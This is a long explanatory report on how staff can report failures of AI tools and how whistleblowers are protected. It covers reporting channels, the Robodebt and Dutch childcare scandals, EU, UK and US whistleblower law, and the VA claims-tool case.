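The guidance favours voluntary reporting out of concern that regulation would stifle innovation. Hospitals may also be more candid if the public cannot identify them. But hospitals with poor oversight may submit no reports, so the collected reports cannot show how often a product fails. Whoever removes the details that identify a hospital should keep the product's name and version, so that other hospitals can tell whether the warning applies to them.

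There is little sign that blinded reporting has become standard practice. In May, the Coalition for Health AI (2026) published detailed playbooks on eight subjects. None of these is blinded reporting, though one covers "education, training, and feedback". The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) describes a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission launched in June. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the certification's five areas, which include monitoring but not blinded reporting by name. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey, the first health system to earn the certificate, named six areas that the Joint Commission assessed, and blinded reporting was not among them either. The detailed standards may still cover it under monitoring.

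The guidance cited the coalition's planned Health AI Registry as an example of how voluntary reporting could help. Healthcare Dive describes the registry as a place to find "model cards", which document a model's intended use and possible risks.

ECRI has come closer to what the guidance proposed. In August 2026 it extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free, confidential service dating from 1972, to cover AI-related errors and near misses. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. But ECRI pointed out that American healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

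### When managers set a warning aside

The VA's channel received no warnings about AI. In two older scandals, staff did warn their managers, and the harm continued.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated calculation, not AI. According to The Canberra Times, from 2015 the government compared the income that people on benefits had reported with averages of their annual pay from tax records, and left them to disprove any resulting debt. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads his pay over all 26 fortnights of the year, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed, even though he correctly reported no income for that period.

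Staff saw the problem with robodebt early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, objected in 2014 to the lack of testing. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired in mid-2017.

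In August 2017 the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, caused income averaging to resume when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate, according to the public service commissioner, quoted in The New Daily (2024). The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. It later reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averages.

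The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income, according to the financial regulator APRA (2024). A second official investigation, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), examined the conduct of 16 current and former officials. The New Daily reports that it found 12 breaches by Campbell, including failures to seek legal advice and to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints.

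Taylor objected to the method itself, so correcting one debt at a time would not have resolved the objection. A channel needs a separate rule for reports that a tool's basic method is wrong or unlawful. Someone who does not run the tool should have to answer them in writing, with legal advice where the law is in doubt.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly stopped childcare benefits for many families and demanded money back. It also used a risk-scoring model to select claims for checks, but the memo central to this case concerned a fraud investigation by staff into parents who used one childminding agency. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), an inquiry that the finance ministry commissioned, traced what happened to the memo.

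Sandra Palmen, a senior technical adviser in the benefits department, wrote the memo on 10 March 2017, two days after the country's highest administrative court had ruled for one of the parents. She proposed finding a solution for the parents and compensating them. One manager called the memo important but had her replace a sentence in which she said she would have advised against fighting the case. The management team discussed the memo on 14 March at an away day.

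In response, the managers set up one group to improve procedures, which finished in mid-2018, and another to negotiate with the parents' lawyer. But the department insisted that parents first produce documents to prove their claims, and the talks failed. According to a record of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the authority did not follow the advice to compensate the parents.

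The memo then became hard to find. It had no date, addressee, author's name or signature, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary, who would have filed it. Auditors who searched for documents on the case in late 2018 looked only at the names of files and folders, and missed it. In June 2019 the responsible minister, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier, and Palmen sent the memo to a colleague that day. Officials mentioned it in a draft fact sheet, then replaced the sheet two days later with one on another subject. PwC found no clear explanation for the change. Interviewees said officials had established that the memo never reached the most senior civil servants, which was probably why they dropped it.

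Parliament received the full text on 4 December 2020 (ministerial letter *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC*, 2021), more than three and a half years after Palmen wrote it. The state secretary agreed that more action in March 2017 could have prevented much misery (Ministerie van Financiën, *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2022).

An ordinary reporting system would have prevented part of this. It gives each report a number, a date and an owner, keeps the original wording when a manager suggests a softer version, and records the decision and its reasons. It could not have made the managers compensate anyone, but if it had sent an unresolved report to the most senior officials after, say, 90 days, they could not have said that the warning never reached them.

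### Measuring whether the channel works

Duke's dashboards show the number of AI issues, safety events and severe events, adjusted for scale and broken down by tool, place and severity. Most deployers could tell from four measures whether their own channel works.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 1,000 uses | Reports ÷ uses of the tool × 1,000 | Zero, or far fewer than a random check of outputs would predict |
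| Share of near misses | Near misses ÷ all reports of harm or possible harm | A low share, because staff may be waiting until someone is hurt |
| Time to a decision | Days from the report to a decision to change, pause or keep the tool | A few reports that stay open for months |
| Share answered | Reporters who received the decision and reasons ÷ all reporters the deployer can contact | A high figure that counts automatic receipts |

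The first measure is easy to misread. Suppose a tool drafts 20,000 notes in three months and staff report 40 major errors, or 2 per 1,000. A random check of 200 notes finds four with major errors, or 20 per 1,000, so the channel is catching about one major error in ten. With only four errors in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%, but the channel is clearly missing most of them. If staff report 80 errors in the next three months and a new random check gives the same result, the tool has probably not got worse, and more of its errors are reaching someone who can fix them.

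The VA cannot yet calculate this measure for its chat tools, because it does not know how often staff use them for clinical work. Counting uses is therefore one of the first things a deployer should arrange with a vendor.

Reports of near misses should normally outnumber reports of harmful events because near misses often happen more frequently, as Joyce and colleagues note. Near misses can fall as a share of reports because staff are afraid to report them or, for example, because staff have stopped noticing the tool's errors, so this measure also needs a random check alongside it.

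When the deployer measures time to a decision, it should include reports that are still open. If it decides seven reports within five days and leaves three undecided for two months, the average for closed reports alone will be five days or less, which hides the delay. Targets can also distort the figures. A manager may close a report as "user error" to meet a deadline, and a ward may send trivial complaints to meet a quota.

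A channel that has received no reports for three months needs a test. A safety manager can enter an invented error for a test patient through the form nurses use, then time how long the report takes to reach someone with the power to suspend the AI tool.

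## Legal protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A hospital may ignore the nurse's report of false allergies, or punish her for making it. Her legal protection depends on where she works and what she reported. EU law protects people who report breaches of certain EU rules. UK law also protects people who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody broke a rule.

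### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets out what each member state's law must achieve, so in practice workers rely on national law, which may give them more protection.

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, suppliers' staff, former staff and job applicants. It also protects colleagues who help them report it. They can report a breach in another organisation they deal with at work, so a nurse can report the vendor as well as her hospital.

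A breach is an act or omission that breaks a rule in one of the areas of EU law that the Directive lists, or defeats the rule's purpose. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true and falls within those areas. She does not need proof, and she stays protected if an investigation finds she was mistaken. She can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide one. Someone who knowingly reports false information can face penalties.

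Private employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. Public bodies must have one too, though countries may exempt those with fewer than 50 workers and municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. The threshold does not apply to many financial firms, so a bank with 30 staff may still need a channel. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. It must open the channel to its own workers and may open it to contractors.

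A worker may go straight to an authority that her country has designated, without first reporting internally. Member states must still encourage internal reports where the employer can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. The authority must give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If the matter belongs with another authority, the one that received the report must pass it on and tell her.

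The conditions for going public are stricter. She is protected if she reported to an authority, whether or not she told her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An unanswered internal report is not enough by itself. She can go public without reporting to anyone first if she reasonably believes one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
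- A report to an authority would put her at risk of retaliation.
- An authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is involved or someone may destroy the evidence.

The Directive bans many kinds of retaliation, including dismissal, bad references, withheld training and ostracism. If the worker goes to court, she has to show that she made a report and then suffered some detriment. The court must then presume that the employer was retaliating, unless the employer proves that it had good grounds. If the hospital moved the nurse to night shifts a month after her report, it would have to show, for example, that it had planned the change before she reported.

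An employer cannot remove these rights by contract. Trade secrets and confidentiality clauses do not block a report if she reasonably believed that revealing the information was necessary to expose the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. But the Directive leaves national rules on medical secrecy in place, which is another reason to identify patients only by case number.

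### How well national laws protect people

National laws often give less protection than this. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises three studies from early 2026. One scored all 27 countries against 20 standards of good practice. The average score was 14.2, and no country complied fully. Most of the laws cover the right people and ban retaliation, but many fail to provide full compensation or temporary help during a case. Another study found that many laws copy the Directive's rule on the burden of proof without ensuring that the burden actually shifts to the employer.

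The lowest score, 14.8%, was for protecting reports that people make as part of their job. This is a problem for a deployer that requires staff to log AI errors, because a court might treat a nurse's log entry as ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. A compliance officer, whose whole job is to find such errors, has even more reason to worry. If a routine report gets no result, either of them may be safer sending a separate one through the whistleblowing channel.

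Staff in Germany should take advice before bypassing their employer. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) notes concern about a German ruling that limits protection for external reports.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

The Directive's list of laws does not name the AI Act, but Article 87 of the Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision on its page *Article 87*.

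Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the AI Act. In July the EU postponed other parts of the Act, but not this article.

Some national laws list the EU acts they cover, so member states may still have to update them. In a guide written before the change, Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be late and noted that Ireland had not yet named a body to receive reports about AI.

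Member states had until 2 August 2025 to complete the legislation that puts the AI Act into practice, and Germany passed its law almost a year late. An early draft amended the country's whistleblower act to implement Article 87. The bill that the government sent to parliament in March 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), also adapted other German laws to the AI Act. The final law appeared in the official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) on 28 July 2026, five days before Article 87 took effect. It makes the Federal Network Agency, a regulator, the central office for complaints about breaches of the AI Act. The agency must forward complaints that belong with another authority, so staff do not need to work out which one is responsible.

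If a country has not updated its law, a nurse at a public hospital can probably claim protection more easily than an employee of a private recruiter. People can often rely on a clear rule in a directive against a public body, but generally not against a private employer. A lawyer could argue that Article 87 binds private employers anyway, because it is in a regulation and regulations apply directly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues instead that the AI Act is a product safety law and the Directive therefore covered it from the start. A worker who relies on either argument is less safe than one whose report also identifies a breach of data protection law, which the Directive names.

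### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. The channel is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised on the channel, says that three staff members receive the reports and that the Office has promised to meet the Directive's deadlines for replies. Under the Directive, people who report to an EU body get the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

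The AI Office cannot act against most deployers. It supervises an AI system in two cases:

- The same company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. There are exceptions, including medical devices and some systems from financial institutions.
- The system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

Even then, the AI Office can act against a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same group. The nurse's hospital bought its note-taking tool from a vendor that uses another company's model, so her report should go to a national authority. If the hospital used a chat assistant from the model's own developer, the AI Office could investigate the developer but not the hospital.

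It is also unclear whether a deployer's staff can use the whistleblower tool to report such a developer. The Commission's page on the tool mentions only people connected to providers. The Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, a page about a second channel, says the whistleblower tool is for people connected to "AI providers or deployers". Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, also includes deployers, but only those that the AI Office supervises. Anyone may use the complaint tool, but they have to give their name, and it covers only systems under the AI Office's exclusive control.

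### What staff can report now and what must wait

Most of the AI Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk systems and do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This law, also called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set new dates:

- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring
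- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices

In the meantime, staff can report breaches of older laws on the Directive's list and of the parts of the AI Act that already apply.

| What an employee finds | Reportable under the Directive today? | What changes later |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter's tool infers candidates' emotions from video interviews | Yes. The AI Act has banned this since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons | Nothing |
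| A hospital gives staff an AI tool and no training or guidance | Probably. Deployers must already take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI | For high-risk systems, the people who oversee them must be competent and trained |
| A hospital knows that a tool puts false facts in patients' records and leaves them there | Probably. Data protection law requires accurate personal data | The AI Act's duties are added if the tool is high-risk |
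| An AI medical device does not meet safety requirements | Yes, under product safety law | The AI Act's duties are added from August 2028 |
| A tool rejects candidates and no person reviews its decisions | Possibly, under data protection rules on automated decisions | From December 2027, missing human oversight can be a breach of the AI Act |
| A tool unfairly rejects more women than men | Not as discrimination alone, unless national law goes further | From December 2027, failures to oversee or monitor the tool can be breaches |

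Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned using AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An employee who discovers a colleague doing this with the company's image generator can report it now.

The Directive's list leaves out the EU's equality laws, but those laws separately protect staff who complain about discrimination. In the *Hakelbracht* case (2019), a Belgian shop manager objected when her employer refused to hire a pregnant woman, and she later lost her job. The EU's Court of Justice held that the protection extends to employees who support a victim informally. A recruiter who defends a particular applicant is in a similar position, but one who has only statistics on anonymous applicants may find it harder to rely on the case.

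Many tools will be exempt from the new duties even after December 2027. If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties start for it, they will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private recruiter that bought a CV-sorting tool in 2026 could therefore keep using it without these duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Vendors update their products often, so staff may argue over whether an update was significant. A worker who isn't sure can describe the update and its date in the report and let the authority decide.

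### Harmful failures that break no rule

An AI tool can harm people even when everyone involved follows the rules. Suppose a hospital trains its staff, has a nurse check every draft note and corrects errors as soon as it learns of them. The tool still puts a false allergy in one note in a thousand, and a tired nurse misses one of these errors. A patient gets a less suitable antibiotic and stays in hospital longer. This is worth reporting, but it is hard to say which EU rule anyone has broken.

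The later dates may not help either, because a note-taking tool that is not a medical device probably falls outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties for high-risk systems would then never apply to it.

Some countries have chosen to protect such reports. Irish law covers danger to anyone's health or safety, and French law covers a threat or harm to the public interest, whether or not it is illegal. The gap may remain in other countries. The *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, found that many of those consulted think the Directive's scope is too narrow, particularly on workplace issues. The Commission is evaluating the Directive and could propose changes, though Nowers reports fears that a revision would weaken it in the name of simplification.

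### Whistleblowing law in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, and it has its own, older rules. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added them to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers Great Britain. Northern Ireland has similar rules.

A report qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that making it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the problems on a statutory list. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, environmental damage and danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger can be past, present or likely, and nobody has to have broken a rule, so a near miss can qualify.

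In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure must contain facts specific enough to be capable of showing one of the listed problems. A report that says only "The AI is unsafe" might fail this test. The nurse's first record would be much more likely to pass because it gives the date, the case number and the exact words of the false allergy.

Workers qualify for protection most easily by reporting to their employer. A worker who reasonably believes that another organisation is mainly responsible for the failure can report to that organisation on the same terms. This could protect a nurse who writes directly to the vendor, although she would still have to leave out patients' details.

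She can also go to a "prescribed person", which is usually a regulator. The government keeps a list of these bodies and what each one covers. For example, the Care Quality Commission covers health and social care in England, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers financial firms. She does not have to tell her employer first, but she must reasonably believe that the matter is within the body's remit and that her information is substantially true. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the right body depends on the sector, and a recruiter may find that none clearly fits.

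A worker who goes to a newspaper must meet further conditions. She must not act for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must normally have reported the problem already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures.

UK law has several weaknesses compared with the Directive:

- Most employers have no legal duty to set up a channel or reply to a report, although banks and the National Health Service (NHS) have rules of their own.
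- Whistleblowing law does not oblige a prescribed person to investigate.
- It covers employees and most agency staff, but generally not volunteers, people who are truly self-employed, or job applicants outside the NHS.
- There is no general presumption of retaliation. An employer has to explain why it treated a worker badly, but a dismissed employee who is too new to claim ordinary unfair dismissal has to prove that the report was the main reason.
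- Deadlines are short. An employee who wants a tribunal to keep her contract going until the hearing must apply within seven days of dismissal. The limit for most other claims has long been three months. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six, so anyone with a claim should check which limit applies.

The law also gives little protection for the way a worker gathers evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure, then told the head. He lost because the Court of Appeal accepted that the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not the report. A nurse who searches other patients' files for more false allergies could lose for the same reason.

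On the other hand, a tribunal can award unlimited compensation to a worker whose employer dismissed her for whistleblowing.

### The nurse's case in both systems

The table assumes that the note-taking tool is not a medical device and that the nurse works in a country that protects only what the Directive requires. It compares her position with that of a nurse in England at each stage, from the first false allergy to a conflict with her employer.

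| Event | Under the EU Directive | Under UK law |
|---|---|---|
| She reports one false allergy that she caught | Probably not protected, since nobody seems to have broken a rule | Probably protected, if she reasonably believes it shows a danger to patients |
| She finds three more, and a manager tells her to correct them by hand and drop the matter. She reports this to the board | Protected if she has reasonable grounds to think that the hospital is breaching data protection law | Probably protected, with stronger evidence of danger |
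| She reports to a regulator | Protected on the same grounds | Protected if the regulator covers the matter and she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true |
| She tells the public | Usually protected only if an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent or manifest | Protected only if she meets the further conditions |
| The hospital moves her to night shifts | The hospital must prove that it had good grounds | The hospital must show its reason, and she can win if her report materially influenced the decision |

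Her case under EU law is weakest at the start, when a report would help patients most. It becomes stronger after the manager's reply, but it still depends on data protection law. The hospital could argue that it complied with that law because she corrected every false allergy by hand. Her case would be stronger if some errors had stayed in patients' records after the hospital knew about them.

She can improve her position by writing about both a possible breach ("The hospital has known since 3 March that this tool puts false health data into patients' records") and a danger to health ("A doctor who believes this entry may withhold penicillin from a patient who needs it"). She should include both statements if they are true, wherever she works.

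UK law would help a recruiter less. A CV-sorting tool that rejects good candidates because of a software fault probably endangers nobody's health, so the recruiter would need to show a reasonable belief that someone had broken a legal obligation, for example under equality or data protection law. A recruiter in the EU would face much the same problem.

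## Legal protection in the United States

The legal protection for the nurse who found the false allergies would depend on her employer and her state. If she worked for a Veterans Affairs hospital, federal law could protect her for reporting a serious danger to patients, even if nobody had broken a rule. If she worked for a private hospital in California, two state laws would apply if it punished her. In a state with weaker laws, she might have to sue after losing her job and persuade a judge that the dismissal went against public policy.

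### Why protection depends on employer, state and harm

Most American employers may dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, and no federal law protects all whistleblowers from dismissal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, describes separate laws that Congress has passed for federal employees, for industries such as railways and food, and for subjects such as fraud. State laws and court decisions cover some of the remaining cases.

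The states differ most in whether they protect employees who report a danger that breaks no rule. California's general law protects only reports of lawbreaking. New York also protects reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). Illinois has a similar protection for all employees.

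Where no statute applies, a dismissed worker can turn to a judge-made rule called the "public policy exception". According to Wilson and colleagues, 44 states have this rule, but courts have required the worker to point to a specific statute that the employer broke. LawAI is more optimistic. It thinks whistleblowing often qualifies if it makes the public safer, but warns that even a lawyer can struggle to predict the result. The nurse would therefore learn whether she was protected only after her hospital had dismissed her.

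| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Does it cover the false allergies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civilian employees | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to health or safety | Probably, once there is a pattern |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Public and private employees in California | A breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation | Only if she reasonably believes that someone broke a rule |
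| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | Fraud against the federal government | Only if they lead to false bills |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against investors and some other kinds of fraud | No |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Most private employees | Dangers to workers | No, because the danger is to patients |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private employees below supervisor level | Pay or working conditions, raised as a group | Only if the nurses also raise their own conditions |
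| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone who discloses a trade secret in the permitted way | Suspected lawbreaking | It can stop a lawsuit over secrets but not a dismissal |

Deadlines vary just as much. A worker has 30 days to complain to the US Labor Department under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley. The limit is six months under the National Labor Relations Act and normally three years for a retaliation suit under the False Claims Act. Someone who has lost a job should see a lawyer within days, before working out which law fits best.

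### Reports of lawbreaking in California

LawAI calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at the companies that build the most advanced models, but it applies equally to staff at a hospital or a recruitment firm. An employee can report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The report is protected even if making it is part of her job, so nurses are still protected if their hospital requires them to log AI errors. In some EU countries, such a requirement might weaken their protection. If a nurse shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the hospital must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

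This protection is limited because she needs reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a rule and, as in the EU, a tool can harm patients without anyone breaking one.

California has filled this gap for hospital staff. Section 1278.5 of its Health and Safety Code protects staff who complain about unsafe patient care to the hospital, its accreditor or a regulator. If the hospital punishes them within 120 days of the complaint, the court presumes retaliation unless the hospital shows otherwise. The nurse could use this law as soon as she made her first report. A loan officer or recruiter has no equivalent law and would have to identify a broken rule.

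Unlike UK law, section 1102.5 has no provision for reports to the AI vendor. A nurse in California would be safer reporting to her manager first and asking the hospital to pass the report on.

### Fraud, discrimination and danger to workers

An AI error can fall under the False Claims Act if an employer uses the faulty output to claim federal money. Suppose a note-taking tool adds diagnoses that patients do not have, and the hospital then bills Medicare for treating them. A billing clerk tells her manager, who leaves the tool running because income has risen. The Act punishes anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. An honest mistake is not fraud, but continuing to bill after the clerk's warning could be. The Act protects her reasonable efforts to stop the false bills, including internal reports. If the hospital fires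 her for them, a court can order it to reinstate her and pay twice her lost wages.

The US government relies heavily on whistleblowers in civil fraud cases. Their tips led to nearly $53 billion in recoveries from 1987 to 2023, around 70% of the total, according to Luskin in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

Securities law offers similar protection. If a listed bank tells investors that it has validated its credit model, and an employee knows that it has not, Sarbanes-Oxley protects her if she reports this to her manager or to the government. The Dodd-Frank Act offers larger compensation, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018 it has protected only people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wilson and colleagues note that both laws apply only to illegal conduct or to statements that mislead investors. If a company has promised nothing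 about the safety of its AI, there may be no misleading statement to report.

The Consumer Financial Protection Act also protects staff who report breaches of consumer finance law, including the ban on discrimination in lending. A loan officer who believes that a scoring model unlawfully rejects women is protected if she reports it to her own employer.

A recruiter who reports a biased hiring tool can rely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination and retaliation against employees who oppose it. In July 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many federal employment cases, held that federal employees' reports of Title VII discrimination do not support a whistleblower appeal. Batiste, in *AGBOKE v. MSPB*, summarises the ruling as meaning that these complaints belong with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

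Workplace-safety law covers only AI failures that endanger staff. It would not cover the false allergies, but it might cover a tool that rates patients' risk of violence and repeatedly gives low scores to people who go on to attack nurses.

### Complaints that staff make together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. If four nurses sign a letter saying that checking the tool's drafts adds an hour to each shift, or that the hospital blames them for its errors, the hospital may not punish them for the letter. The Act can also protect a nurse who speaks alone if she is raising a shared complaint or trying to start a group one.

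A letter that mentions only patients is riskier. In the *Waters of Orchard Park* case (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that the call was unprotected because the nurses made it for the residents and not for themselves or their colleagues. A letter from nurses about false allergies is safer if it also describes any effect on their own work. The Act does not cover government employees, contractors or supervisors, and a senior nurse who directs others may count as a supervisor.

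A joint complaint is also harder to dismiss. Wilson and colleagues cite Boeing, where whistleblowers had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another. They argue that a collective complaint would have made it harder for the company to suppress them one by one.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Someone who wrongly discloses a vendor's trade secrets can face a lawsuit or even prosecution. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. LawAI points out that this immunity does not cover telling a newspaper, or telling a regulator about a danger that breaks no law.

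Most staff at deployers will not need this immunity, since they can report what a tool did without revealing how it works. Patient confidentiality is a greater problem for the nurse, but federal health privacy rules allow her to give patient information to a health oversight agency, an accreditor or her own lawyer if she believes in good faith that her hospital's care endangers patients. She may do so even if the hospital has not broken the law.

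Confidentiality agreements are another deterrent. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements. A hospital or bank can put similar wording into a severance agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses against whistleblowers, but few people want to test this at their own expense.

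### What federal employees can report

The Whistleblower Protection Act is broader than most of these laws. It protects a federal employee who discloses information that she reasonably believes shows a breach of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to her own supervisor and reports she makes as part of her normal duties. Employees whose main job is investigating and disclosing wrongdoing must prove more.

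The Act does not cover officials in policy-making posts, and staff of the Federal Bureau of Investigation come under separate rules, as the appeals court in Washington noted in *Garret O'Boyle v. DOJ*.

An employee who believes that her agency punished her for a report usually takes these steps:

1. She complains to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that can investigate and seek a remedy.
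2. If it declines to act, or 120 days pass, she can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment.
3. The Board decides whether it has jurisdiction. She has to make specific allegations that, if true, would show that she made a protected report and that it contributed to her punishment.
4. If the Board has jurisdiction, she must prove those allegations. The agency can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.
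5. If she loses, she can go to a federal appeals court.

The third step ends many cases before anyone hears evidence, and the Board has sometimes required too much of employees at that stage. FedManager's *Court of Appeals Reverses Dismissal of Whistleblower Case by MSPB* describes how the Board wrongly considered the merits of a Department of Homeland Security employee's appeal and dismissed it. Heelan's *MSPB Must Determine Jurisdiction Over IRA Claims On Face Of Complainant’s Allegations* explains another case, in which the Federal Circuit held that the Board may not use the agency's version of the evidence to decide whether the allegations are sufficient.

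### The Veterans Affairs claims tool

The same question arose over an AI tool at the VA. Veterans injured during their service can claim monthly payments, and in 2021 they waited more than 100 days on average for a decision. VA staff must first translate the veteran's description into the department's own categories, such as "tinnitus" for "ringing in the ear".

The VA built the Claims Attributes API to do this automatically. Its benefits team developed the tool with Nelson Colón Vargas, a Presidential Innovation Fellow, one of the technologists the government brings into agencies for a limited time. The VA was therefore both developer and deployer. Presidential Innovation Fellows' own account, *Using machine learning to deliver veterans’ benefits faster*, describes what is probably the same tool under another name. It credits the tool with processing over 400,000 claims without human intervention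 and saving $1.5 million in labour. The tool was regarded internally as a success, so anyone who doubted it was also disputing that view.

In October 2020 another fellow, Babatunde Oguntade, joined the VA to help shorten the wait. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, sets out what followed, based on the later court ruling:

- **March 2021:** Oguntade told his supervisor that the tool's claimed gains, which included cutting three to five days from each decision, "were not tethered to the truth". He later analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated ones.
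- **April 2021:** He published a blog post about the problems, with the VA's approval.
- **May 2021:** The VA had repackaged the tool as a new version, without changing the model inside it, and put it back into use. He took his concerns to the chief technology officer.
- **July 2021:** The chief technology officer recommended ending his contract. The next day the VA withdrew the tool because its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The VA removed Oguntade on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

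The recommendation to end his contract came a day before the withdrawal. This timing could help either side. Someone may have wanted him gone before the tool's failure became official, or the two decisions may have had separate causes.

Oguntade's post also appeared on a federal website in June 2021. *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (Oguntade, 2021) reports that the tool, as designed, entered claims into the system a few hours sooner than the manual process. But those claims then took 88.2 days to finish, compared with 83 days for the others, so the tool would have seemed successful to anyone who measured only the first step.

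Chance is very unlikely to explain a five-day gap across so many claims. A difference between the two groups of claims might explain it, since nobody assigned claims to the tool at random. The tool's claims listed fewer medical conditions (nine on average, compared with 11), so they should have been simpler, which would tend to narrow the gap. But they also passed through more offices, and the post does not establish why.

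The post was milder than the warnings Oguntade gave inside the VA, where he said the tool "was giving wrong predictions". In the post, the tool's classifications were about as reliable as manual ones (0.83 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect), measured by how many entries staff later removed. He blamed the delay on "possible operational inefficiencies" and thought the next version might be faster. The VA could use the post against him. But the legal test is whether he reasonably believed what he reported, and the VA's own reason for withdrawing the tool supports his main point, that it did not save veterans time.

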